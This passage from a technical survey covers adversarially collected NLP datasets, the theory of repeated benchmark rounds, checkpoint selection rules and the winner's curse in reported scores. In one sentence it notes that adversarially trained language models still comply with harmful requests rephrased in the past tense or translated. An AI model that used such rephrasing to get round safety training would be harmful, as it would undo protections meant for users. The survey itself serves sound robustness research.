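On the "Beat the AI" questions, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. When the researchers added their original 23,100 training questions to both sets, the advantage was still 9.1 points on the questions written against RoBERTa, 9.3 on those written against BERT and 6.2 on those written against BiDAF. Other models gained less. BERT scored 5 points lower on the questions written against BiDAF, and ELECTRA showed no clear gain from training on questions written against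 it.

RoBERTa scored lower on 11 of the 12 outside datasets when trained on the questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions, with an average drop of 5.9 points across all 12. BERT did significantly better with ordinary training questions on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six of those. When the questions were collected against ELECTRA instead, RoBERTa's average drop was 2.3 points.

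DROP is the exception among the 12, and its writers also had to beat a model. Many of its questions require arithmetic or counting, which writers in the new study also used against BERT. In samples of 100 questions, numerical reasoning was needed for 11 of those that fooled BERT, 18 of those chosen at random from all questions written against it, and 7 of the ordinary ones. The gain on DROP therefore fits the pattern that adversarial data helps on similar adversarial data.

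Writers also asked fewer questions of some kinds. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates, so writers had little reason to ask about them. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore sees fewer examples of a common and easy kind of question.

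### Keeping only the successes did most of the damage

The middle column of the table separates the effect of writing questions against a model from the effect of beating it. Training on a random sample of the questions written against BERT lowered RoBERTa's scores on the outside datasets by only 1.3 points, relative to training on ordinary questions. It also brought similar gains on "Beat the AI" to training only on the questions that BERT got wrong. Most of the loss on the outside datasets therefore came from discarding the questions that BERT had answered correctly.

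One likely reason is that the successes cover a narrower range of questions. Wrong answer keys may be another. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded a person's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were faulty. Some faulty questions would have remained, and selecting only the questions the model appeared to get wrong raises their share.

Training only on adversarial questions lowers accuracy on ordinary ones, but adding ordinary questions to the training data recovers most of that loss. On the development set of the original data, RoBERTa scored 41.4% after training only on questions that had fooled BERT, 72.6% after training on those and the original questions together, and 73.5% after training on the original questions alone. *Models in the Loop* (2021) also reports that mixing in SQuAD questions reduces the drop in performance on SQuAD.

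But the mixture did not keep RoBERTa's average score on the 12 outside datasets from falling. Training on the original 23,100 questions alone gave an average of 46.6%. Adding 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2%, whereas adding a random sample of questions written to fool BERT raised it to 47.0%, and adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7%. The 46.6% is reported without a measure of variation between runs, so the two small gains are uncertain. Such variation is less likely to explain the drop of more than four points.

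Bartolo and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa did worse on ordinary SQuAD questions when their training questions were written against a stronger adversary. When the adversary was BiDAF, a much weaker model, the two scored only 2.1 and 2.8 F1 points lower on those questions than when trained on SQuAD itself. Bartolo and colleagues infer that a stronger adversary pushes writers further from ordinary questions, but note that BERT and RoBERTa might simply be bad at learning from questions designed to beat them.

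### Evidence from hate speech detection

Training on the four rounds of hate speech data from Dynabench produced a better result on an outside test. Kiela and colleagues report that the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separately built suite of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had tested. *Learning from the Worst* (2020), the detailed account of the project, also reports improvement on such tests.

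This counts against the idea that adversarial training data help only on adversarial tests. But it does not isolate the adversary's contribution, because the project also relied on trained analysts and paired examples, and no second group of analysts wrote the same amount of data without a model. Dinan and colleagues did collect a matching set of ordinary offensive messages, and people found the classifiers trained on adversarial messages harder to fool, but that is also an adversarial test.

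Later rounds can also fill a known gap. *Hatemoji* (2021) added three rounds of hateful messages with emoji. The best earlier model had an F1 of 0.85 on the text-only test sets but 0.49 on the emoji ones. Models trained on the emoji rounds still scored 0.84 on the text-only sets, and the best of them scored 0.83 across all seven rounds.

Results from automated versions of the method also depend on the test. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) trained a generator to imitate the human attacks in round 1 of Adversarial NLI. Its examples made a classifier more robust to the later rounds, but reduced accuracy on round 1 until the generator had learned from 8,000 human examples. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies repeated rounds to reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The attack used to find failures no longer worked after two rounds,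 which is evidence of robustness to that attack only. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes adversarially trained language models that still fail when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of data against fixed models, but adversarial data may need many rounds to cover enough kinds of example. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this with 20 rounds of NLI data in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this many rounds feasible, they used only ten passages, taken from old books on subjects such as yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday.

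They ran three versions of the experiment in parallel, with different workers in each:

- no model: people wrote hypotheses without seeing any predictions
- fixed adversary: people wrote against the same RoBERTa model in every round
- updated adversary: people wrote against a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after each round on everything collected so far

Each version produced 11,000 hypotheses, 550 per round. Other workers labelled each hypothesis as entailed or not, without seeing the writer's label, and it was kept if three out of three agreed, or four out of five after an initial disagreement. That left 7,684 hypotheses written with no model, 7,102 written against the fixed adversary and 6,911 written against the updated one. The training sets included hypotheses that the adversary had labelled correctly, as did the random selection in Kaushik and colleagues' study.

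For the final test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten passages, with no model involved. They removed 21 that too many crowd workers had labelled differently. People answered the rest with 93.2% accuracy.

Models trained on ordinary data did best for the first four rounds, but more ordinary data soon helped little, and the models trained on adversarial data overtook them. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated adversary reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for that model. The model trained with a fixed adversary scored between the two, so updating the adversary improved results further. All three differences were statistically significant.

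Differences between the hypotheses may explain this. In the last round, one person writing without a model stated that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, while another writing against the updated model stated that he "had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which a reader can only work out by counting. Hypotheses written against the updated model were longer on average than those written without a model (12.1 words instead of 10.1) and less similar to each other. Their labels were also harder to predict from the hypothesis alone, with a classifier scoring 69.7% compared with 75.4%.

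Some of the benefit was specific to the adversary's model family. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a different pretrained model, on the same three datasets, it scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed adversary's data and 85.8% with the updated adversary's data. The datasets ranked in the same order, but the updated adversary's data reduced errors by only about 16% compared with ordinary data.

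Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial examples better value for a large dataset, because adding more ordinary ones helped so little.

### Do ten passages generalise?

Wallace and colleagues treat the ten passages as a small version of the whole task. They argue that if 20 rounds can cover most of what can be inferred from ten passages, a much larger effort might do the same for NLI in general. The passages span science, history, biography and fiction, and the test set covers many kinds of reasoning, so the result reflects more than one narrow skill.

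However, every test hypothesis was about a passage the models had seen in training, with about 700 training hypotheses per passage. Round 1 of Adversarial NLI had about eight training examples per passage. Collecting 700 for each of its 2,080 passages would require nearly 1.5 million verified examples.

The researchers also tested their final models on other passages, using HANS and a MultiNLI test set whose genres differ from its training data. All three models scored about the same as the initial model, which was not trained on any of the new data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many rounds can improve coverage of familiar passages, but it provides no evidence that the improvement carries over to new ones.

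The test set may also slightly favour adversarial data. Its writers meant the examples to be challenging and loosely followed the categories of reasoning that Williams and colleagues had used to analyse Adversarial NLI. A test of everyday inferences about the same passages might show a smaller difference.

### A mathematical model of the rounds

Twenty rounds is the most that anyone had tried by 2022, so experiments alone could not show what happens in the long run. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied the question mathematically. Call the examples one ultimately cares about the target distribution, and the examples available at the start the starting distribution. Each round then has three steps:

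1. Model builders train a classifier that gets at most a share ε of the current training mix wrong.
2. Annotators find the classifier's errors on the target distribution and supply a representative sample of them.
3. The organisers make a new training mix, with equal weight on the starting distribution and on the errors from each round so far.

At the end, the classifiers from all rounds vote on each example, and the majority decides.

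Shirali and colleagues assume in their model that data are unlimited, that some classifier of the kind being trained could get everything right, and that annotators miss no type of error. They chose these generous assumptions partly because they make any negative result stronger. If progress can stall even under these conditions, real projects have no guarantee of doing better.

If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough for a majority vote of the classifiers to be right about every example. No classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistakes, so at most one of the three could be wrong about any example.

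### Why three rounds help

In the first case with ε above zero, the starting and target distributions are the same. A, B and C are the three classifiers, in the order they were trained.

- A learns from the starting distribution alone, so it is wrong on at most ε of the examples.
- B learns from a mix that is half starting distribution and half A's errors. Its errors may all fall in one half, so it can be wrong on up to 2ε of either half.
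- C learns from three equal parts: the starting distribution, A's errors and B's errors. It can be wrong on up to 3ε of any one part.

The majority is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong. To bound how often that happens, multiply the share of examples that one classifier gets wrong by the share of those errors that a later classifier repeats:

- A and B: ε × 2ε = 2ε²
- A and C: ε × 3ε = 3ε²
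- B and C: 2ε × 3ε = 6ε²

The vote's error is therefore at most 11ε². An error of order ε² falls quickly as the classifiers improve, since halving ε divides the bound by four. With ε at 1%, the bound is 0.11%, and with ε at 5% it is 2.75%. With ε at 10%, however, the bound is 11%, which is worse than the 10% that A achieves alone. The guarantee is an improvement on a single classifier only when ε is below about 9%. (A tighter calculation is possible, because B cannot use its whole error allowance in both halves at once. It gives 6ε², which beats a single classifier when ε is below about 17%.)

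If the starting distribution differs from the target, the bound becomes 11ε² + 8εd, where d is the most that any two classifiers' rate of disagreement can differ between the two distributions. The error is still of order ε² if d is about as small as ε. If d is large, the second term dominates, and three rounds may guarantee little or no improvement.

Combining three classifiers this way is an older idea than dynamic benchmarks. Robert Schapire showed in 1990 how to combine three classifiers of error p into one with error of order p², as *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017) recounts. This was an early form of boosting, a family of methods that train each new classifier with extra weight on earlier mistakes.

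### Why more rounds need not help

Shirali and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the vote's error never falls below ε²/8, regardless of the number of rounds or how the organisers weight the votes. To prove this, they construct a series of classifiers that all share a small set of errors, though each is wrong on at most ε of the training mix.

Suppose, for example, that ε is 10% and the target distribution consists of 800 equally common examples. Every classifier gets 20 examples wrong, of which one is shared by all the classifiers and the other 19 are ones that no earlier classifier got wrong. A new classifier is then wrong on 2.5% of the starting distribution and on one in 20, or 5%, of each earlier classifier's errors. Both error rates are within the 10% limit, so training has succeeded by the model's standard. But no vote among the classifiers can correct the shared error,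 because they all make it.

After 20 rounds, the errors of any one early classifier make up less than 5% of the training mix. A new classifier can repeat all 20 of those errors and still stay within its allowance. Old mistakes can therefore return as new ones reduce their share of the mix, and the series can continue forever. The vote remains wrong on one example in 800, or 0.125%, which is exactly ε²/8.

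This is a worst case and need not occur. The error after three rounds is guaranteed to be at most 11ε², which is 88 times the lower bound of ε²/8. "No provable benefit beyond three rounds" therefore means that further rounds aren't guaranteed to improve the order of the error. A real project could still reduce its error many times over after round 3 without contradicting the theorem.

To see how often progress stalls, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and on SNLI. They trained a small model on each dataset and kept only the examples it classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They then repeatedly trained new models of the same type, each time giving more weight to examples that earlier models had got wrong. They repeated this simulation 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI. On both datasets, the average error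 of the models' majority vote levelled off above zero.

The runs also showed signs of the mechanism in the proof. Final error tended to be higher when the early classifiers' shared errors overlapped more with the majority vote's errors, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.68 in the two simulations. These simulations used weak models and a fixed pool of examples with no human writers, so they support the theorem's relevance but don't show where a project like Dynabench would stall.

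### Nested rounds and noisy labels

A more complicated, hierarchical design has a better guarantee. The organisers run three rounds and treat the majority vote as one classifier. Annotators look for that classifier's errors, which the organisers add to the starting mix for another three rounds. They repeat this process once, and the three combined classifiers then vote. If the starting and target distributions are similar, the final error is of order ε³.

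Shirali and colleagues proved that the worst-case error is of order ε³, rather than the ε⁴ that would result if each layer squared the error. The first group of classifiers is wrong on a share of order ε². The second group's classifiers only have to keep their errors within a few multiples of ε on those mistakes, so the group can repeat a share of order ε of them, which gives ε³.

The gain matters only for classifiers that are already very accurate. The proven bound is 543ε³ when the two distributions are the same, which is lower than 11ε² only if ε is below about 2%. The design also requires nine rounds of training in a fixed order. Shirali and colleagues considered boosting-like methods that keep making the classifier more complex and can in theory reach zero error, but concluded that these would be too slow or require too much computation.

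All these guarantees assume correct labels. Suppose instead that there are two possible labels, 5% of the target distribution is labeled at random, and ε is 1%. The first classifier will disagree with half of the random labels, or 2.5% of all examples, whatever it predicts. Its real errors make up at most another 1%. So at least 2.5/3.5, or 71%, of the "errors" that annotators find are randomly labeled examples. The next training mix is half these errors and half the starting distribution, so at least 38% of it has random labels, up from 5%.

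Shirali and colleagues proved that such examples can remain a substantial share of the mix for many rounds if they are more common than real errors. Bad labels become concentrated in adversarial test sets in the same way, but here they also affect what the next model learns. Verification would weaken the effect, since people tend to disagree about examples with no clear answer. The four-out-of-five rule in the 20-round experiment was stricter than Adversarial NLI's check and probably removed many of these examples.

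### How the theorem fits the 20-round experiment

Wallace and colleagues found that adversarial data showed an advantage only after the fourth round, while Shirali and colleagues proved that progress can stall after the third. These results are compatible, mainly because the two papers use "round" to mean different things.

The theory assumes that each round supplies unlimited data and reveals every type of error the classifier makes. Each round of the experiment supplied 550 hypotheses before verification, from people who looked for whatever errors they could find, so many of the model's weaknesses would have remained undiscovered after three rounds. Later rounds could help simply by adding more examples and more kinds of error, but the theory's assumptions exclude both effects.

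The error rates also differ in scale. The best RoBERTa model in the experiment was wrong on 15.6% of the test hypotheses. If ε were that large, the three-round bound of 11ε² would be about 27%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The worst-case floor would be about 0.3%, which leaves the model plenty of room to improve.

Finally, the theory's three-round guarantee applies to a vote among the classifiers from all rounds, while the experiment tested a single model trained on all the data collected so far. The theory's guarantee for a single model is weaker. By the twentieth round, the starting distribution would make up only a twentieth of the mix, so the latest classifier could be wrong on up to 20ε of it. The experiment reduced this risk of forgetting by also training on hypotheses that the adversary had got right.

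Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because scores on their held-out validation examples had begun to level off. At that point, the best RoBERTa model was still nearly 9 points below human accuracy. It is unclear whether the model, the writers or the kind of forgetting that the theorem describes caused this leveling off.

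## Which held-out data should pick the checkpoint?

A training run produces many checkpoints, and a robustness score describes only the one researchers select. They usually evaluate every checkpoint on a development set and keep the one that scores highest. This is uncontroversial when the development and test sets are random samples of the same data. When the test set is adversarial, researchers have to decide whether to select on ordinary or adversarial examples, which can favour different checkpoints.

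*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* reports one model's accuracy at three stages of training. The researchers started with a model that did well on ordinary NLI data, trained it further on round 1 of Adversarial NLI, and then on generated imitations of the human attacks.

| Stage | Round 1 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21 | 90 | 86 |
| After training on round 1 | 44 | 82 | 77 |
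| After training on the best imitations | 51 | 75 | 66 |

Choosing among these stages by accuracy on SNLI or MultiNLI would mean keeping the starting model and reporting 21% on round 1. Choosing by accuracy on round 1 would pick a model that scores 51% on that round but gets a third of MultiNLI wrong.

The conflict is this sharp partly because the later stages used only adversarial data. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ordinary and adversarial data together, its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at about 91% while its score on Adversarial NLI rose. The choice of development set probably matters less with mixed training.

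### How a development set picked the adversary

Researchers also have to pick the model that writers will attack. Nie and colleagues used the adversarial development set from round 1 to choose the training settings for their round 2 models.

These adversaries scored 68.7% on the round 1 test set, compared with 54.0% for RoBERTa trained on the same data without round 1. Writers in round 2 therefore had to fool models that already correctly labeled many of the pairs that had fooled BERT. Most of the improvement probably came from training on round 1 rather than from the choice of settings, but the published figures do not separate the two. If the researchers had picked the settings on MultiNLI instead, writers might have faced models with different weaknesses, and the round 2 test set would contain different pairs.

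The adversaries were new models trained with the winning settings, so any luck that had helped the winning model on the development set did not carry over to them.

### What adversarial development data share with the test set

Adversarial NLI has a development set for each round, which researchers can use to pick a new model's checkpoint. Each development set closely resembles the test set for the same round because both consist of verified errors by the same adversary. A checkpoint can therefore do well on either set by making different mistakes from the adversary's.

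Some of the same people also wrote pairs for both sets. If a checkpoint leads because the phrasing is familiar, its lead should shrink on pairs by the reserved writers, whose work appears only in the test set. There is no similar way to check whether the lead depends on the adversary, because every pair in a round's test set fooled the same model or group of models.

Ordinary development data avoid both problems, but they may not distinguish a robust checkpoint from a fragile one. For example, McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT scored nearly the same on MultiNLI but very differently on parts of HANS.

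### Ordinary scores barely track some challenge sets

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured how closely scores on ordinary data and challenge sets move together during training. They trained BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and other models ten times each with different random seeds. Within each run, they ranked the checkpoints by accuracy on one dataset and again on another. They calculated the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They then averaged this correlation over the seeds.

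The correlations were above 0.95 among SNLI and the two MultiNLI development sets, but low between these sets and many of the challenge sets. They were especially low for two parts of the Stress Test collection, one that tests numerical reasoning and one that adds irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true". The low values are more striking because nearly all scores rise from around chance early in training, which tends to push such correlations up.

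Two consecutive checkpoints could differ greatly on the numerical part while MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed. The final checkpoints of runs that differed only in their seed were up to 10 points apart on the numerical part and 4 points apart on HANS.

To find the source of this instability, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of accuracy into two terms. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a training run gets example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let N be the number of examples. Accuracy is the average of the Cᵢ, so its variance across runs is:

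Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) × Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The second sum covers every pair of different examples. The single-example term depends on how often individual answers change from run to run. The between-example term depends on whether answers to different examples change together, because two examples have positive covariance if runs tend to get both right or both wrong.

Suppose a run has a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 examples right. If the answers are independent, accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the examples come from ten templates, and each run gets all 100 examples of a template right or all of them wrong, the standard deviation is 15.8 points. Each answer still has a 50% chance of being right, but the 1,000 answers are now equivalent to only ten independent ones.

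The table gives the results for BERT as square roots, in percentage points, so the two terms add up only when squared. The "hard SNLI pairs" are those that the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues got wrong.

| Dataset | Total | Single-example term | Between-example term |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Hard SNLI pairs | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
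| Stress Test, numerical part | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

On the numerical part, about 99% of the variance comes from answers that change together. HANS, whose examples come from templates, shows the same pattern. In its most closely linked pair of examples, one premise is "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited", which entails that the author encouraged the lawyer. The other is "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager", which does not entail that the senators supported the manager. A model that understands how such clauses work will get both right.

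### Picking the checkpoint on the challenge set itself

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues also tried picking BERT's checkpoint on 80% of each challenge set and testing it on the remaining 20%.

| Tested on | Checkpoint picked on MultiNLI | Checkpoint picked on the same challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Stress Test, numerical part | 41.1 | 48.2 |
| Stress Test, word-overlap part | 59.9 | 66.0 |
| Stress Test, antonym part | 62.9 | 67.2 |
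| HANS | 61.6 | 64.3 |
| Hard SNLI pairs | 80.9 | 81.0 |

On the numerical part, BERT gained 7 points without any change in its training. However, the results did not become reliably more stable. The standard deviation between seeds fell from 3.5 to 2.6 points on the numerical part but rose from 0.9 to 2.7 on the word-overlap part, which contains the irrelevant phrases. Zhou and colleagues advise against using such scores as benchmark results because these sets are easy to overfit.

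The choice of rule also affects a comparison in the Adversarial NLI paper. Nie and colleagues tuned their models on the development data of each stress test and reported 80.6% for RoBERTa on numerical reasoning, compared with 28.8% for an earlier model. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier studies had picked their models on ordinary validation data. The different rules might account for several points of that gap, but far from all of it. RoBERTa trained without the adversarial data scored 62.1% under the same rule, and this fairer comparison suggests that training on Adversarial NLI helps.

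Most of the sets that Zhou and colleagues studied were not adversarially collected. The most unstable ones came from rules or templates rather than from people writing against a live model. The hard SNLI pairs come closest to an adversarial test, because a classifier's errors determined which pairs were included. Scores on these pairs were almost as stable as scores on ordinary data, and the choice of development set made practically no difference to them.

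### A direct test on Adversarial NLI

Adversarial NLI should behave more like the hard SNLI pairs than like HANS, because people wrote its hypotheses one at a time about thousands of different passages. The available figures fit this. *Enhancing Transformers with Gradient Boosted Decision Trees for NLI Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports a mean accuracy of 57.6% on the three development sets combined, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points over 20 seeds. Independent coin flips on all 3,200 pairs would give a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the reported figure shows no sign of large groups of answers changing together.

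There has been one small comparison of the selection rules on this benchmark. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained the smaller BERT on MultiNLI and picked the model in three ways. The scores are medians of three runs. DNLI is a collection of other language tasks converted into NLI.

| Model picked on | Adversarial NLI | DNLI | SNLI |
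|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development data | 27.7 | 54.2 | 80.0 |
| Several development sets merged | 27.4 | 54.8 | 79.9 |
| Each dataset's own development data | 28.0 | 56.7 | 80.3 |

The rule for picking the checkpoint hardly affected the score on Adversarial NLI. The largest difference was 0.6 points, or about 13 of the 2,200 test pairs the paper lists, and could easily be due to chance.

However, this model had not trained on any adversarial data, and it scored below the 33% expected from guessing under all three rules. A selection rule can only help if some checkpoints are clearly better than others, and here none may have been. Models trained on adversarial data can change much more, as the three-stage example showed, but Liu, Zheng and colleagues did not compare the rules for such a model.

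Picking the checkpoint purely by accuracy on round 3 could also favour the one that has learned the least, because RoBERTa scores below chance on that round after ordinary training. An untrained model that gives every pair the same label would score higher, getting about a third of them right. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern inside the smaller RoBERTa when they took predictions from each layer. Higher layers did better on nearly every other test, but on Adversarial NLI the first four layers scored close to chance and the higher ones about four points below it.

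Merging development sets avoids choosing between them, but the largest set then dominates the overall score. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained models on four datasets together, the merged development set had 53,570 examples, only 2,200 of them from Adversarial NLI. A checkpoint that was 5 points better than another on Adversarial NLI but 0.3 points worse on the rest would have had a lower overall score.

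### When ordinary accuracy and robustness move in opposite directions

Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on ordinary development data can also select a less robust one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) explain in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that if a pattern is helpful in the training data but misleading elsewhere, relying on it more raises accuracy on ordinary data and lowers it where the pattern misleads. For instance, an image classifier may learn to recognise an object by its usual background.

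They tested this on medical images by retraining the last layer of existing classifiers for between one and ten epochs (passes through the training data). Among classifiers with the same pretrained base, those with higher accuracy on ordinary images tended to do worse on images that differed from the training data. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all the bases and looked only at classifiers trained for ten epochs, so a study that compares only final checkpoints can miss it. They also found inverse patterns, to some extent, in four of five further datasets.

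Such conflicts are plausible in adversarial data, since writers search for patterns that mislead a model. Teney and colleagues also cite earlier results on three NLI benchmarks that show an inverse pattern, although results on question answering, where the test data differed less from the training data, show a positive one.

Even a single challenge set may have no single best checkpoint. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) followed the model MT-DNN through three epochs of training on MultiNLI. On HANS, further training improved some categories and worsened others, and the ones that got worse all depended on sentence structure. The small differences in MultiNLI development accuracy (85.7%, 86.7% and 86.6%) don't reflect these changes.

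### Three selection rules and the scores they produce

Researchers in domain generalisation face the same choice. They train a model on several kinds of data, called domains, and test it on one it has not seen. A model might learn from photos, paintings and cartoons, for example, and then have to classify sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven image collections under three selection rules:

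- **Training-domain validation.** Hold back part of each training domain, pool these parts, and keep the model that does best on them. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** For each choice of settings, train several models, each without one of the training domains, and test each on the domain it missed. Keep the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains are all drawn from one larger family.
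- **Test-domain validation, or "oracle" selection.** Keep the model that does best on held-back examples from the test domain. This uses information that the model's developers are not supposed to have.

The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method meant to make models rely on patterns that hold in every domain. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour relates to their label differently across domains.

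| Accuracy | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all seven collections | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM, all seven collections | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM, Colored MNIST | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

The selection rule changes which method looks better. Ordinary training has the higher average under the two rules that use only training domains, while IRM is slightly ahead under oracle selection. Colored MNIST causes the reversal. Without it, ordinary training would average 69.5, 68.7 and 70.7 under the three rules and stay ahead of IRM under all of them. The choice of rule has a very large effect on Colored MNIST, which is built around a misleading cue, but changes the average on the other datasets by only a couple of points.

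Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a stated selection rule is incomplete, because choosing settings is itself a form of learning. They do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, and ask researchers to label such results clearly. They also limited oracle selection to 20 test-domain evaluations per method, one for each choice of settings, using only the final checkpoint of each run. Someone who tries every saved checkpoint on adversarial development data has much more freedom.

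The advantage of the oracle rule shrinks when one model has to be used for several test domains. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the rule gained 0.07 to 1.26 points over ordinary selection when they could pick a separate model for each test domain. When they had to pick one model for three domains, the gains fell by 35% to 79%.

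### Near-ties, loss functions and early stopping

Two studies from 2026 examine how to choose among the checkpoints of a single run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, first prove that no rule based only on the training domains can always find the best checkpoint. Suppose two checkpoints give different answers to some input. One possible test domain contains only that input, with the first checkpoint's answer as the correct label, and another contains the same input with the second checkpoint's answer as the label. The training data are the same in both cases, so any such rule must sometimes choose wrongly. It can still work well if the test domain resembles the training domains in some known way.

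Their experiments had 540 training runs with 51 checkpoints each. They considered all checkpoints within half a point of the highest validation accuracy and chose the one whose probabilities were most reliable on the validation data. Compared with always taking the most accurate checkpoint, this changed mean accuracy on the unseen domain by only +0.21 points on the 360 runs that they had not used to develop the method, with an interval that includes zero. But across all 540 runs, 14.1% lost at least one point, and the worst 5% lost about three points or more. Checkpoints within half a point of each other on ordinary validation data can therefore differ much more on an unseen domain.

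The half-point limit was essential. When the researchers dropped it and chose the checkpoint whose confidence best matched its accuracy, they got the completely untrained checkpoint in about 95% of runs on one image collection. That checkpoint was right only about 2% of the time, but an untrained model can meet this criterion if its confidence is as low as its accuracy.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, kept the validation data fixed and varied the measure used to pick the checkpoint. The measure can be the score that will be reported or the validation loss, which also depends on how confident the model was. For each run, they calculated how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score reached at any point in training, as a percentage of that best score.

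They found that the better measure depends on when training stops. For small networks trained with the standard loss on 26 tabular datasets, the table shows the shortfall that 95% of runs stayed below. The final score was macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight.

| When the choice was made | Picked by macro-F1 | Picked by validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| After the full training run | 17.1% | 31.2% |
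| With early stopping after 20 epochs without improvement | 43.4% | 33.5% |

A likely reason is that a score such as macro-F1 changes only when an answer flips. It can stay flat for 20 epochs while the loss is still falling, so training stops too soon. The experiments used ordinary test data and no language models, so the percentages do not carry over to Adversarial NLI. But the experiments do show that a description of a selection rule needs more than the name of the development set, because the measure and the stopping point can also matter.

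### What each rule measures on an adversarial benchmark

Picking the checkpoint on ordinary data is appropriate for measuring how robust a model is when its developers did not know what kind of attack to expect. If the model was trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, this is training-domain validation. Another checkpoint from the same run might score higher, but the developers would have had no way to identify it.

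Picking the checkpoint on the development set of the same adversarial round suits the narrower question of how well a model can do on one adversary's errors when its developers have similar errors to tune on. This resembles oracle selection even if the model also trained on that round, because the development and test sets consist of the adversary's errors, while the training data are mostly pairs that the adversary got right. The benchmark's rules allow this, and the test pairs stay unseen, but the score is not comparable with one from a checkpoint picked on MultiNLI.

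A version of leave-one-domain-out validation would treat each round as a domain. Researchers could train on ordinary data and round 1, pick the checkpoint on round 2, and test it on round 3. That comes closer to measuring how a model will cope with the next group of attackers. Adversarial NLI allows only a weak form of this test, because rounds 2 and 3 both targeted RoBERTa, and the checkpoint could still benefit from making different mistakes than RoBERTa does.

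Picking the checkpoint on the test set leaves no unseen data for measuring its performance. One example is VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images in which the common answers differ between the training and test sets. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that VQA-CP had no official validation set and that almost all published methods chose their models on the test set.

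## How much does reporting the best checkpoint inflate the score?

Suppose a training run produces ten checkpoints, each of which would label 45% of pairs correctly on an unlimited supply of pairs like those in round 2 of Adversarial NLI. The development set for that round has only 1,000 pairs, so chance moves each measured score a little above or below 45%. Researchers who report the highest of the ten scores will therefore usually report more than 45%, an effect known as the winner's curse.

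### The arithmetic for equally good checkpoints

If a model has true accuracy a, its measured accuracy on N randomly chosen examples has this standard error:

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) / N)

With a at 45% and N at 1,000, that is about 1.6 points. A single score is too high about as often as it is too low, so its average error is zero. If the errors of k scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest score exceeds the true accuracy by:

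average excess = e(k) × standard error

Here e(k) is the average of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten checkpoints e(k) is 1.54, so the excess is about 2.4 points. On 50 examples the standard error is 7 points, so the excess is about 11 points.

| Equally good checkpoints | e(k) | Excess on 50 examples | On 1,000 examples | On 3,200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
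| 2 | 0.56 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 15.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The last column is for the three development sets of Adversarial NLI combined. Comparing 50 checkpoints instead of 10 raises the excess by less than half, while evaluating on 50 examples instead of 1,000 makes it four and a half times as large.

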